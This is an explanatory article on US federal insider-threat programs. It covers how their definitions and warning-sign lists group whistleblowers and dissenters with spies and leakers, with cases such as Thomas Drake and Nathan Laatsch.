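# Whistleblowers treated as insider threats in security programs

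## What insider-threat programs are and how the US federal program began

An insider-threat program is the staff, rules and tools that an organization uses to deter, detect and respond to harm from people with inside access. Companies run such programs too, often under the name "insider risk". President Barack Obama created the US federal program by executive order in October 2011, after an Army private had given hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret material. Critics have objected from early on that the program puts people who expose wrongdoing under the same suspicion as spies. Its defenders answer that whistleblowers have lawful channels, and that someone who gives secrets to a newspaper has chosen not to use them.

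Suppose four people at one agency know about the same classified surveillance project. The first sells the project's files to a foreign intelligence service. The second believes the project is illegal and gives the files to a reporter. The third also believes it is illegal, but writes to the agency's inspector general, the internal watchdog authorized to receive such complaints. The fourth argues in meetings that the project is a mistake and says nothing to anyone outside those meetings.

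All four are insiders, people with authorized access to an organization's information, systems, buildings or people. The sale is espionage. The employee who went to the reporter leaked, which means disclosing confidential information without permission. That employee is also a whistleblower, an insider who discloses what they reasonably believe to be wrongdoing or serious danger, whether or not the law protects the disclosure. (Many leaks have other purposes, as when officials leak to win an argument over policy.) The employee who wrote to the inspector general is also a whistleblower and has probably made a protected disclosure, one whose content, recipient and manner meet the conditions of a whistleblower law, which makes retaliation for it illegal. The employee who argues in meetings is a dissenter, someone who openly disagrees with the agency, and has disclosed nothing.

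US whistleblower law generally forbids managers to punish federal employees for reporting what they reasonably believe to be illegality, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial danger to public health or safety. If the information is classified, the law protects only disclosures to authorized recipients, such as an inspector general, and not disclosures to the press, however serious the wrongdoing.

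People can move between these categories. Thomas Drake, a former senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic eavesdropping service, tried for years to alert superiors and Congress to waste before telling a journalist about it. Prosecutors indicted him under the Espionage Act in 2010 and eventually dropped the charges, according to McClatchy's *Obama's Crackdown Views Leaks as Aiding Enemies of US* (2013), the newspaper investigation that brought the federal program to public notice. In the same story, R. Scott Oswald, an employment lawyer, defended the administration as a friend to whistleblowers and distinguished people who complain through internal systems, as Drake first did, from leakers who illegally make classified information public.

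### Fort Hood and WikiLeaks

The program followed two failures to notice an insider in time. On November 5, 2009, Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people and left 43 others wounded or injured at Fort Hood, a base in Texas. Federal authorities had been monitoring his emails to a cleric with links to al-Qaeda. Defense Secretary Robert Gates asked a panel to complete a review by mid-January 2010. The Department of Defense's *DoD Independent Review Related to Fort Hood* found that the military had put great effort since September 2001 into protecting its bases from outsiders, but that its policies were poorly suited to internal threats. Commanders had no clear set of indicators (behaviors or circumstances that a program treats as warning signs) and no integrated way to collect and share such observations. The panel recommended teaching supervisors what to look for and pooling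 what they see. It was writing about violence, but within three years the government was applying the same method to leaks.

Chelsea Manning, then an Army private known as Bradley Manning, downloaded documents from a classified network, and WikiLeaks began publishing them in 2010. eWeek's *WikiLeaks Controvesy Highlights Insider Threats* recounts that Adrian Lamo, a former hacker to whom Manning had allegedly boasted by instant message, exposed the leak. Monitoring software played no part in its discovery.

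The attacks of September 11, 2001 revealed how badly agencies shared information, and over the next decade they gave one another more access to their holdings. After WikiLeaks, they restricted some of that access. The State Department, for example, suspended access to its database of diplomatic reporting through the government's Secret-level network. The White House's *U.S. Government Mitigation Efforts in Light of the Recent Unlawful Disclosure* (2010) lists this step among many others that agencies had taken or planned by December 1, 2010. The Pentagon was disabling removable storage on its classified networks and developing procedures to detect unusual behavior by users, which the White House compared to the way credit card companies look for fraud. Military commands were setting up "Insider Threat Working Groups". The intelligence agencies planned to monitor activity on all their classified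 computers and have analysts examine anything suspicious. Agencies were therefore preparing the main technical parts of the later program ten months before the executive order.

On November 28, 2010, the White House Office of Management and Budget ordered every agency that handled classified information to set up a team of counterintelligence, security and computer-security experts to check its defenses. Jacob Lew, the office's director, followed this on January 3, 2011 with a memorandum to agency heads, *Initial Assessments of Safeguarding and Counterintelligence Postures for Classified National Security Information* (Lew, 2011). This guidance drew the first organized protest. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected that it recommended watching for such things as employee "grumpiness" to find potential leakers. POGO and allied groups wrote to Lew asking for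 a review limited to the problem at hand, then met administration officials. In POGO's *Obama's New Executive Order Has More Balance than Initial Post-WikiLeaks Response*, its policy director, Angela Canterbury, recalled that the officials shared the groups' concerns, which "had fallen off their radar in the scramble to respond". The people drafting Obama's executive order therefore knew about the risk to whistleblowers months before he signed it.

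McClatchy reported that an internal review after Manning's disclosures found "wide disparities" in how well US intelligence agencies could detect security risks and concluded that all of them needed better defenses. The story names no agencies and gives no measurements, so it supports the case for a common standard but doesn't show how large the gaps were. The National Security Staff had formed an interagency committee to study the breach, and that committee proposed a new structure to oversee how the whole government handles classified information. The senior committee at the top of that structure had been meeting informally since June 2011, according to the White House's *Safeguarding the U.S. Government's Classified Information and Networks*.

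### The executive order and the minimum standards

President Obama signed *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011) on October 7, 2011. Under the order, each agency that operates or accesses classified computer networks must name a senior official who oversees the sharing and protection of classified information, run a program to detect and prevent insider threats, assess its own compliance every year, and allow outside assessments. A steering committee under the budget office and the National Security Staff supervises this work. The order made the Secretary of Defense and the director of the NSA jointly responsible for technical standards. It also created the Insider Threat Task Force, chaired by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it one year to issue minimum standards that would bind the executive branch.

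The order rests on the president's authority under the Constitution and existing law, so a later president can amend or revoke it without Congress. It gives employees no right they could enforce against the government in court. One clause excludes lawful, protected whistleblowing from the program's targets. POGO welcomed that clause but noted that the order was only a framework and that much would depend on how agencies carried it out.

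On November 21, 2012, about six weeks after the one-year deadline, Obama sent agencies the National Insider Threat Policy and the Minimum Standards for Executive Branch Insider Threat Programs. Agencies had 180 days to establish a program. The policy and standards both appear in *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, a collection from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center that opens with the 2011 order. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017) counts 26 standards.

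Obama's covering memorandum also named a wider set of dangers than the order had. The order deals with classified information and the networks that hold it, while the memorandum adds "violent acts against the Government or the Nation" to espionage and unauthorized disclosure. McClatchy presented the Fort Hood shooting and Manning's disclosures together as the program's background, but a fact sheet from the National Insider Threat Task Force mentions only WikiLeaks as the reason for the task force's creation. The wording of the two documents fits the fact sheet's account for 2011, but by late 2012 the program covered violence as well as leaks and spying.

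The policy stayed out of public view for seven months. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists*, Jonathan Landay and Marisa Taylor of McClatchy obtained a copy independently and reported on it on June 20, 2013, and the government's counterintelligence office then released the text. By then Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had given newspapers top-secret documents about the agency's collection of telephone records. Steven Aftergood, who ran the federation's project on government secrecy, told McClatchy that nothing the government had done in two years had stopped Snowden and that this cast "a shadow over this whole endeavor".

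Aftergood's point is a strong criticism of the restrictions on removable storage, which agencies had been tightening since 2010, because Snowden carried the files out on a thumb drive. It is a weaker criticism of the program as a whole, because the 180-day deadline for setting up agency programs had passed only in May 2013, and the Defense Department was still building its program in June.

The program has continued under each president since. In November 2018 the National Insider Threat Task Force added a "maturity framework", a set of optional improvements for agencies that wanted to go beyond the minimum. The FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, jointly lead the task force. Government Executive's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) reported plans to shrink or close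 the center, but the task force's website lists training for 2026. September 2026 was again National Insider Threat Awareness Month, according to WaterISAC's notice to water utilities, *National Insider Threat Awareness Month 2026* (2026).

In June 2026 President Donald Trump rescinded National Security Directive 42, a 1990 directive on the security of government systems (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). The 2011 order relies on that directive for the powers of the Defense Secretary and the NSA director over technical standards. Other sections of the order establish the task force and require agencies to run insider-threat programs.

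### Agencies and people within its scope

The 2012 policy applies to every executive department or agency, whatever its mission, that has access to classified information or operates a classified network, and to every employee with access. Under the policy, "employee" includes members of the armed forces, consultants, contractors, subcontractors and grantees, and excludes only the president and vice president. Nearly 5 million people had access to classified material in 2013, according to McClatchy. The National Insider Threat Task Force's fact sheet puts the number of covered agencies at more than 70. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) announced forthcoming, separate rules for companies with classified contracts in its notice *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry*.

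Because coverage depends on access to classified information, it includes agencies whose work has little to do with spies. Reason (2013), a libertarian magazine, pointed to the Social Security Administration, the Department of Education, the Peace Corps and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. There is a security argument for including them, since a classified document from a minor agency is as valuable to a foreign intelligence service as one from the Pentagon. The National Insider Threat Task Force also accepts that agencies with few cleared staff and little classified material need less protection, and the policy lets them scale their programs to the risk.

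Agencies may, however, add their own requirements to the minimum standards, and some soon did. McClatchy found that the Army had ordered its personnel to also report unauthorized disclosures of unclassified information, including details of military facilities and activities. Whistleblowers at such an agency could come to the program's attention without ever having handled classified information.

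### From warning sign to referral

An insider-threat program starts with a definition of insider threat that includes espionage, terrorism and unauthorized disclosure, and a list of indicators that might point to them. Within 30 days of starting work, and every year after that, cleared employees are trained to recognize the indicators and to report coworkers who show them. User activity monitoring, software that records and analyzes what a person does on an organization's network, also checks for unusual behavior on classified systems. Reports and alerts go to a central team, which can combine them with other agency records, including personnel and disciplinary files, foreign travel, financial disclosures and polygraph results. Analysts look for a pattern because a single indicator "may say little", according to the National Insider Threat Task Force. If the pattern worries them, the program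 opens an inquiry to determine whether a threat exists. If one may exist, the program refers the matter to security or counterintelligence officials, the inspector general or a law enforcement body such as the FBI.

The task force describes much of this as a way to help. It says that an employee in trouble may have no bad intent, and that early intervention can save a career or a life. A senior Pentagon official similarly told McClatchy that supervisors who learn of an employee's money problems or declining work can relieve the pressure before it leads to theft, violence or espionage. The process can also harm an employee who is never charged with a crime. A June 2012 Defense Department strategy required security managers to reprimand workers or revoke their security clearances, the official permission to see classified information, after one severe breach or several lesser ones. Losing a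 clearance usually ends a career in national-security work.

Inspectors general receive complaints from whistleblowers, and they are also among the offices that insider-threat programs can refer cases to. The same office may therefore hold both an employee's complaint and a file on that employee as a possible threat.

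## How one definition came to cover spies, leakers and dissenters

The National Insider Threat Policy of November 2012 defines an insider threat as the danger that someone with authorized access will use it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The damage can include "espionage, terrorism, unauthorized disclosure of national security information" and "the loss or degradation of departmental resources or capabilities". The definition does not mention whistleblowing or dissent, but some of its phrases are broad enough to cover them. The full text is in the founding documents published by the National Counterintelligence and Security Center.

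### The wording of 2012

The definition concerns what an insider *will* do, so program staff have to predict a person's behavior using only what that person has already said and done. Dissent mostly comes under the definition as evidence for these predictions. For example, an employee who argues in meetings that a surveillance project is a mistake has done no harm, but a coworker or analyst may take the argument as a sign that the employee will leak information.

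Ilana Greenstein, a former CIA case officer, told McClatchy that raising a problem had instantly made her "a security threat". She had used the CIA's internal process to allege mismanagement of its operations in Baghdad, including that her security chief had deleted details about safety risks from cables. She said security officials then began to scrutinize her. The CIA also tried to get the Justice Department to open a criminal case after she mentioned in a polygraph test that she was writing a book, which CIA employees may do if they submit it for review. The CIA would not comment, so the account is hers alone. The events may predate the 2012 definition, since McClatchy described the program as extending to other agencies what the intelligence services had done for years.

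The words "wittingly or unwittingly" make the definition apply regardless of intent. A government question-and-answer page, *Insider Threat*, explains that an unwitting insider doesn't realize that their behavior exposes the country to harm, perhaps because of poor training or negligence. Including such people makes sense for security, because a file is lost whether someone steals it or leaves it on a train. But it also means that a good motive can't exclude anyone. A fact sheet from the National Insider Threat Task Force made the wording harsher by describing someone who "misuses or betrays" access, again "wittingly or unwittingly", although "betrays" seems a poor fit for a careless employee.

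The phrase about disclosure is narrower, but its scope is unclear because it uses "national security information", which the policy doesn't define, instead of "classified information", which it does. The two terms probably mean the same thing here, since the policy's stated purpose is to protect classified information. Other agencies' definitions vary in scope. The Department of Energy's *Insider Threat* definition explicitly refers to unauthorized disclosure of "classified information". The glossary entry *insider threat* from NIST, the federal standards institute, says only "unauthorized disclosure", with no limit on the kind of information. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists "unauthorized disclosure of information" alongside espionage, terrorism, corruption and workplace violence. An employee who gives a reporter unclassified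 information about waste at their agency could fall under CISA's wording but not under the Energy Department's.

All these versions keep the word "unauthorized". An inspector general is authorized to receive disclosures, so on a fair reading an internal complaint is not a harmful disclosure under any of them.

The last phrase, about resources and capabilities, is the broadest because it doesn't require disclosure. Suppose an engineer uses knowledge gained through authorized access to persuade Congress to cancel a failing surveillance system. The agency has lost a capability as a result. A careful official would say that the definition requires harm to the security of the United States and that canceling a bad project causes none, but an official who believes the project is vital to national security could conclude the opposite.

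In a 2024 guide, the National Insider Threat Task Force concluded from this definition that programs must cover not only computer networks but also classified information in every form, including paper, and the activities of people with physical access to it.

### The Pentagon's definition and the 2016 statute

The Defense Department's own definition, as McClatchy reported it in 2013, described an insider threat as an employee with a clearance who harms "national security interests" through "unauthorized disclosure, data modification, espionage, terrorism, or kinetic actions" (a military term for physical force) that result in lost or degraded resources or capabilities. This is broader than the 2012 policy because it doesn't limit the kind of information disclosed, but narrower because the loss of a capability must result from a listed act. An engineer who testifies against a failing system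 would therefore be harder to classify as an insider threat.

Officials disagreed about how broadly the Pentagon's definition applied. *What is "Insider Threat?"* (2016), in the Navy magazine CHIPS, quoted nearly the same definition from a Navy instruction of August 2013, then narrowed it to violence and disclosures of classified information that damage national security. A senior Pentagon official told McClatchy one could argue that the rape of military personnel was an insider threat, and complained that "nobody has a model" of what a program should look like.

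Congress adopted a different definition in section 951 of the defense authorization act for 2017, which became law on December 23, 2016. The text appears as a note in the U.S. Code's *Security clearance investigations* (2017). The definition closely follows one written a year earlier by a committee of the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an association of government officials and contractors. INSA (2015) said that most existing definitions were "not inclusive" and that several industries had found them an obstacle to running programs. The heads of the Defense Security Service and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center endorsed the new wording. INSA's explanation discusses workplace violence but not whistleblowers.

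Section 951 applies to the Defense Department and covers anyone who "has, or once had" authorized access, so a retired official can be an insider threat. The person must commit either a destructive act or "an act in contravention of law or policy" that caused or "might result in" harm. The harm can be to "government or company information, resources, or capabilities" and need not affect national security.

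Section 951 requires that a person break a law or policy, which neither earlier definition did. This protects dissenters, because arguing in a meeting breaks neither. The statute is less favorable to whistleblowers. "Policy" includes an agency's internal rules, so an agency can widen the definition by writing a new rule. For example, a contractor's employee might violate company policy by copying billing records to prove that the company is cheating the government. The employee would fit the definition because the records are company information and the company may lose money. Whistleblower law may protect the employee, but the definition makes no exception for whistleblowers.

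The statute also drops the list that put leaking next to espionage and terrorism, so it doesn't explicitly equate leakers with spies or terrorists. But it covers more kinds of people than the 2012 policy did, from spies to employees who mishandle a spreadsheet.

The Department of Defense's *The DoD Insider Threat Program* (2024), the instruction that now governs the Pentagon's program, uses this definition and adds physical harm to oneself. This puts a soldier at risk of suicide in the same formal category as a spy. The purpose may well be to get the soldier help, and the instruction requires the program to comply with whistleblower protections. But it also requires program staff to look for "concerning behaviors", which are actions suggesting that an insider *may* be planning something that *may* be an insider threat. This reintroduces prediction, which the statute had reduced by focusing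 on acts.

A separate law, enacted on December 31, 2011 and now in the U.S. Code as *Insider threat detection*, requires the Pentagon to watch its information systems for people who open, use or send protected material without permission. That material includes "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but is restricted by the government. The Pentagon's program has therefore legally covered more than classified material almost from the start.

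### Documents that group leakers with spies

Officials can apply a broad definition with restraint. Several documents show how security officials described leakers to one another and to the workforce.

The oldest document, *Wikileaks.org* (Horvath, 2008), predates the program. In this secret report for the Army Counterintelligence Center, Horvath considered whether the website was becoming a reference source for foreign intelligence services, insurgents and terrorists. WikiLeaks obtained the report and published it in March 2010. An Army spokesman confirmed that it was real, according to *Pentagon Sees a Threat From Online Muckrakers*, a news story that Transcend reprinted.

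In an Army report quoted by Harper's in *The Pentagon Loses a Skirmish with WikiLeaks* (2010), Michael Horvath reasoned that WikiLeaks depended on its sources trusting it to keep them anonymous. He wrote that exposing, firing or prosecuting "current or former insiders, leakers, or whistleblowers" could destroy that trust and deter others. The report therefore proposes the same treatment for all three groups. But it concerned people who supplied WikiLeaks with information, so it is poor evidence of how the Army regarded employees who complained to an inspector general. It was also one analyst's assessment and set no policy.

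The Defense Department's June 2012 strategy for the program is more direct, telling managers to "hammer this fact home" to the workforce that "leaking is tantamount to aiding the enemies of the United States". The comparison is based on the effects of leaking, regardless of what the leaker revealed or why. The Pentagon declined to answer when McClatchy asked how the program would deal with a leak like the Pentagon Papers, the secret history showing that successive administrations had misled the public about Vietnam.

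"Treason 101" was an online tutorial that taught employees of the Department of Agriculture and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to recognize the psychological profile of spies. Critics often cite its title, but the tutorial is weaker evidence than the strategy, because a course about spies doesn't have to cover leakers. However, agencies used it in a program that also looks for leakers, so employees learned one profile for a category that includes several kinds of people.

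Similar training continued for at least a decade. The Defense Information Systems Agency's course *Insider Threat* (2024) used the Pentagon's older definition, which included unauthorized disclosure. It then gave figures from a study of known American spies, 70 percent of whom had volunteered to spy. The course presented these figures as a guide to insider threats in general, though a study of spies is not evidence of how press leakers behave.

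The Army covered the widest range of information by requiring reports of unauthorized disclosures even of unclassified information. Its order ignored the government's own test of harm, under which officials are supposed to classify information if its release could damage national security. Some unclassified details, such as a unit's movements, can still endanger people, but the order was not limited to such details, so it also covered disclosures about the condition of a barracks.

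The Pentagon has organized its insider-threat work along the lines of the definition. Its insider-threat center, described in DCSA's *DOD Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center (DITMAC)*, analyzes potential insider threats, advises on cases of possible violence and receives reports from military organizations and industry about unauthorized disclosures. Handling these cases in one office makes it easy to apply the same methods to everyone involved, though it doesn't prove that staff treat them all alike.

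### Four kinds of insider compared

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, has produced both a spy and a press leaker in recent years. Ron Rockwell Hansen, a former DIA officer, received ten years in prison for trying to pass defense information to China (Department of Justice, *Former Intelligence Officer Convicted of Attempted Espionage Sentenced to 10 Years*). Henry Kyle Frese, a DIA employee, pleaded guilty to disclosing classified information to two journalists in 2018 and 2019 (Department of Justice, *Former DIA Employee Pleads Guilty to Leaking Classified Information to Journalists*). The table adds the two kinds of insider who, unlike these two men, needn't break any law.

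| | Spy | Press leaker | Internal whistleblower | Dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Motive** | Money, ideology, coercion or resentment | Exposing wrongdoing, winning a policy argument, resentment or vanity | Stopping wrongdoing, sometimes mixed with resentment | Changing a policy or decision |
| **Recipient** | A foreign government | A reporter, and through the reporter everyone | An inspector general or another authorized recipient | Colleagues and superiors |
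| **Legality** | A serious crime | Often a crime if the information is classified; otherwise perhaps only a breach of policy | Lawful, and usually protected if the disclosure meets the law's conditions | Lawful, but whistleblower law may not apply because there is no disclosure |
| **Harm** | A foreign power gains secretly, and the government may not know for years | Adversaries can read the material, but so can voters, courts and Congress | Little risk to secrets; the agency may face embarrassment or lose a project | No loss of secrets; some friction at work |
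| **Fitting response** | Counterintelligence investigation and prosecution | An inquiry into the leak that weighs the damage, and a separate one into any wrongdoing revealed | Investigate the complaint and protect the person who made it | Answer the argument |

Motive is a poor way to tell spies, leakers and dissenters apart. Resentment can drive any of them, and a spy may be as sincere as a whistleblower. Who received the information is a better guide, and investigators can usually establish that from evidence. The content matters too, since a reporter may receive either proof of a crime or the name of an informant.

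### Aftergood's objection and the defenders' reply

Steven Aftergood, writing for the Federation of American Scientists when the 2012 policy became public, objected that grouping spies, terrorists and leakers together as "insider threats" lets the government direct its spy-hunters and counterterrorism specialists at people it suspects of leaking. He pointed to the policy's instruction to use counterintelligence against insider threats, and to the standards that give program staff training in counterintelligence and access to "all relevant databases and files".

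The policy's own definitions support him. They describe counterintelligence as work against spying, sabotage and assassination on behalf of foreign powers, organizations or persons, or against international terrorism. An employee who talks to an American newspaper is working for none of these, though an official could argue that WikiLeaks is a foreign organization. The policy nevertheless assigns counterintelligence to the whole category. Counterintelligence methods suit opponents who are professionally trained in concealment and backed by a foreign state, so an agency that uses them on an employee with a complaint will collect far more about that person than a leak inquiry needs. It may also learn who else has been talking to reporters about lawful subjects.

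Aftergood was describing what the policy allowed, and he gave no case in which an agency had misused it. Harsh treatment of leakers also predated the policy. Prosecutors had indicted the NSA official Thomas Drake under the Espionage Act two years earlier. Aftergood proposed reducing official secrecy instead, citing Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's argument that people respect secrets more when the government keeps fewer of them. Less secrecy might remove some reasons to leak, but agencies would still need a way to protect the remaining secrets.

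Defenders of the single category argue that spies and leakers use the same access to copy files, and that nobody monitoring the network can tell at that point where the files will go. An agency that waited to learn the motive would usually learn it too late. In their view, a program has to look for any unauthorized copying and let investigators distinguish spies from leakers afterward.

They also argue that a leak can do as much damage as espionage. If a file names an informant, that informant is in danger whether an employee sold the file or gave it to a website out of conscience. President Obama made this argument in May 2013, when he defended criminal investigations into leaks by saying that leaks could put soldiers and intelligence officers at risk. Publication can be worse than espionage because it makes the material available to every government, and a spy usually serves only one. Horvath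 had made the same point in 2008. Dark Reading's *Army* (2010) quoted his warning that leaked Army material could be valuable to foreign intelligence services, foreign militaries and insurgents.

The argument from access is strong and justifies a common system for noticing unusual downloads of classified files. It doesn't justify a common response, because by the time an agency disciplines or prosecutes someone, it normally knows where the files went. The argument from damage is sound for some leaks, such as one that exposes an informant, but newspaper leaks differ from spying in two ways. The government learns of a newspaper leak on the day of publication and can start limiting the harm, whereas the CIA for some time failed to notice that its officer Aldrich Ames was spying for the Soviet Union. Publishing a secret may also reveal an abuse that citizens can then stop, which selling it to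 a foreign service can't do.

Neither argument applies to internal whistleblowers or dissenters. An employee who writes to an inspector general shares the information only with people allowed to see it, and one who argues in a meeting releases nothing an adversary could read. The definition can be justified in covering them only by claiming that complaint and disagreement predict betrayal.

### The case of Nathan Laatsch

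A recent prosecution seems at first to support that claim. Nathan Laatsch joined the DIA as a civilian in 2019 and worked as an IT specialist with its Insider Threat Division, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*. In March 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government, offering finished intelligence reports, some unprocessed intelligence and other classified documents. "I do not agree or align with the values of this administration," he wrote, as quoted in ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*.

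The FBI received a tip, and an undercover agent replied to Laatsch, posing as the foreign government. Laatsch had attached photographs of two government identification cards with his name and face blacked out, but other details on one card identified him. He copied classified material by hand at his desk and carried the notes out in his socks and lunchbox. On May 1 he left a thumb drive holding nine documents in a park in Arlington, Virginia. He returned to a park there on May 29 to transfer more than 20 others, and agents arrested him.

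Laatsch pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026, to transmitting national defense information to a foreign government. JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty* reported that the defense had agreed to recommend at least 11 years in prison and the prosecutors no more than 18. The recommendations alone don't bind the judge, who could impose up to life. The judge will sentence him on January 27, 2027. The court papers don't name the country, but ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, cited a *Washington Post* report that it was Germany.

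Laatsch's case partly supports the definition's defenders. Political disagreement, as well as greed, can lead a trusted employee to offer secrets to another state. Laatsch told the FBI that he was not opposed to payment but mainly wanted the other country's citizenship. John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, called disclosing government secrets a "serious crime, not a form of dissent". That description clearly fits Laatsch, who had lawful ways to object and offered a foreign government a general supply of intelligence without claiming that the documents revealed wrongdoing.

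But Laatsch's case doesn't show that an agency needs one category for spies and dissenters. A definition limited to giving secrets to foreign governments would have covered him. He was discovered because he offered secrets to one, and the published accounts don't describe any open dissent at work that colleagues could have reported, or credit the DIA's insider-threat program with finding him. From mid-April, the DIA's cameras recorded him taking notes, but the FBI had already been investigating for weeks. Even if he had complained to everyone in the office, his case alone couldn't show how many other employees disagreed just as strongly and kept every secret.

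The case also weakens the argument from damage. If Laatsch had given his notes to a newspaper, every hostile government could have read them, while a friendly government might have kept them to itself. Judged by damage alone, the newspaper leak would probably have been the worse offense. Most people would still call approaching a foreign government the greater betrayal, because they also care about whom an insider chooses to serve.

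Aftergood's objection still holds after the Laatsch case, because Laatsch was a proper target for counterintelligence investigators. Frese's case is a better test of the objection, since he worked for the same agency but disclosed classified information to journalists. Under the 2012 definition, officials have no reason to treat him differently from Laatsch.

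## Lists of warning signs and how often they flag innocent people

Agencies give program staff lists of indicators to help them predict who may do harm. Some indicators concern what people do with files and computers, and others concern moods, beliefs and private misfortunes. Most of the lists include unhappiness, and someone who has found wrongdoing at work is likely to be unhappy there. Agencies have a reason to watch such people if unhappiness predicts betrayal, but otherwise much of their suspicion will fall on innocent people.

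### What the lists contain

The January 2011 memorandum from Lew at the White House budget office came with a checklist. Agencies had to state whether they used a psychiatrist and a sociologist to measure "relative happiness as a means to gauge trustworthiness" and "despondence and grumpiness as a means to gauge waning trustworthiness". They also had to state whether they looked for unexpected "cultural and societal differences" among people with clearances, recorded anyone's involvement with sites like WikiLeaks before or after employment, or required all employees to report contacts with the media. The checklist also contained ordinary security questions, such as what the agency did when an audit showed someone exceeding their permissions or writing data to removable media.

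On March 29, 2011, Lew replied to the watchdog groups that the checklist imposed no new requirements and that agencies only had to assess how well they met existing ones. POGO's *OMB's Confusing Reply to Concerns* objected that the covering memorandum referred to building upon an existing requirement, so agencies might well have taken the checklist as a plan for improvement. Under the checklist, agencies also had to establish any "required programs/processes" they lacked, but it didn't mark which questions described requirements. A security manager could therefore have taken the question about grumpiness as advice. POGO didn't name any agency that had hired a psychiatrist to measure grumpiness.

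Some security specialists doubted that such measures would work. In Dark Reading's *Obama Administration Post-WikiLeaks Memo Raises Question Of 'Trustworthy' Users* (2011), the consultant Eric Cole gave the example of someone behind on alimony, who shows a standard red flag but may have no wish to harm the country. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought Manning had apparently acted from conscience rather than for money. A search for money troubles could have missed the leaker who prompted the memo. Alex Hutton of Verizon was more favorable, and thought judging people's trustworthiness could give useful signals if an agency also had proper controls on its data.

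Other lists included signs that could apply to ordinary employees. A Department of Education training manual, quoted by McClatchy, warned that "certain life experiences" might turn a trusted user into an insider threat. Its examples were stress, divorce, financial problems and "frustrations with co-workers or the organization". An online pamphlet from the Defense Security Service, the predecessor of DCSA, listed working outside normal duty hours among many "reportable" behaviors. The pamphlet said that not every such behavior meant someone was a spy, but that "every situation needs to be examined".

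The FBI's *The Insider Threat*, a guide for companies that want to protect trade secrets, lists "personal factors" that may make spying more likely and "behavioral indicators" that may be a clue to it. The personal factors include debt, marital conflict, disagreements with managers, a wish to help the "underdog" or a particular cause, and the thrill-seeking of a "James Bond Wannabe". The behavioral indicators include taking documents home without permission, copying material unnecessarily, and unreported foreign travel. The FBI warns that many people show some or all of these signs and that most never commit a crime, but critics who quote the line about the underdog usually leave this warning out.

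Most agencies have adopted the traditional red flags for espionage, such as financial stress, unusual hours and sudden wealth, and added their own, according to Truthout's *Obama's Plan to Crack Down on Whistleblowers Leaked*, a reprint of a second McClatchy investigation. The article also quotes a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, which named the arrival of younger workers "raised on the Internet" as a trend that exposes organizations to insider threats, though that description fits too many people to help identify a spy.

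### Indicators that whistleblowers share

The table sorts examples from the four lists into two groups. Indicators of conduct describe acts that someone can check, usually in a record, while indicators of attitude or circumstance describe what a person feels, believes or is going through. The answers in the last column are judgments based on what whistleblowing usually involves, and they would differ from case to case.

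| Indicator | Issuing body | Kind | Would a typical whistleblower show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappiness, "grumpiness" | White House budget office | Attitude | Often |
| Contact with the media | White House budget office | Conduct | Only if they go to the press |
| Exceeding computer permissions | White House budget office | Conduct | Seldom |
| Frustration with the organization | Department of Education | Attitude | Almost always |
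| Stress | Department of Education | Circumstance | Often, especially after retaliation |
| Divorce, financial problems | Department of Education | Circumstance | No more than others, unless retaliation costs them their income |
| Working odd hours | Defense Security Service | Conduct | Sometimes |
| Wish to help the "underdog" or a cause | FBI | Attitude | Often |
| Disagreements with managers | FBI | Circumstance | Almost always |
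| Worry about being under investigation | FBI | Attitude | Often, after complaining |
| Unnecessary copying, taking files home | FBI | Conduct | Sometimes, to keep evidence |
| Unexplained wealth, unreported foreign travel | FBI | Circumstance and conduct | No |

Whistleblowers show most of the attitudes on the lists but commit few of the acts. The main exception is copying documents, which they may do to keep proof of something they expect their employer to deny or destroy. An employee who tells an inspector general about documents doesn't need to copy them if the office can obtain them itself.

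Retaliation can make whistleblowers look more like insider threats. According to Nextgov's *Insider Threats ≠ Hackers* (2013), Patrick Reidy, a former FBI chief information security officer, said the most valuable tool for finding insider threats was human resources information about who was facing discipline or dismissal and whose work was declining. A manager who wants to punish a whistleblower can create such a record with a few bad reviews. A Pentagon official told McClatchy that supervisors might use the profiles against legitimate whistleblowers, and that laws against retaliation don't stop anyone from profiling them first.

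### The critical path model

The lists would deserve more trust if a sound theory connected unhappiness with betrayal. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015), published in a CIA journal, offers a leading candidate. It describes a "critical path" by which a troubled employee becomes a dangerous one.

The path begins with predispositions, meaning problems a person brings to the job, such as a psychiatric disorder, poor social skills, a history of breaking rules or ties to people with hostile interests. Personal, professional or financial stressors, such as a death in the family or a bad performance review, then put pressure on the vulnerable person. The person begins to show concerning behavior, from arguments with coworkers to security violations. Finally, the organization responds badly by ignoring the signs, investigating clumsily or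 dismissing the person without thinking about what might follow. Risk grows as these factors accumulate, roughly in that order, and good management can take a person off the path.

The evidence for warning signs comes from people who did harm. Shaw and Sellers cite a group of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had difficulties with alcohol. They also cite an unpublished analysis by Rhiannon Weaver of Carnegie Mellon University, in which 78 percent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government. In another set of offenders, 80 percent had come to their employer's attention beforehand for problems such as lateness, arguments or security violations.

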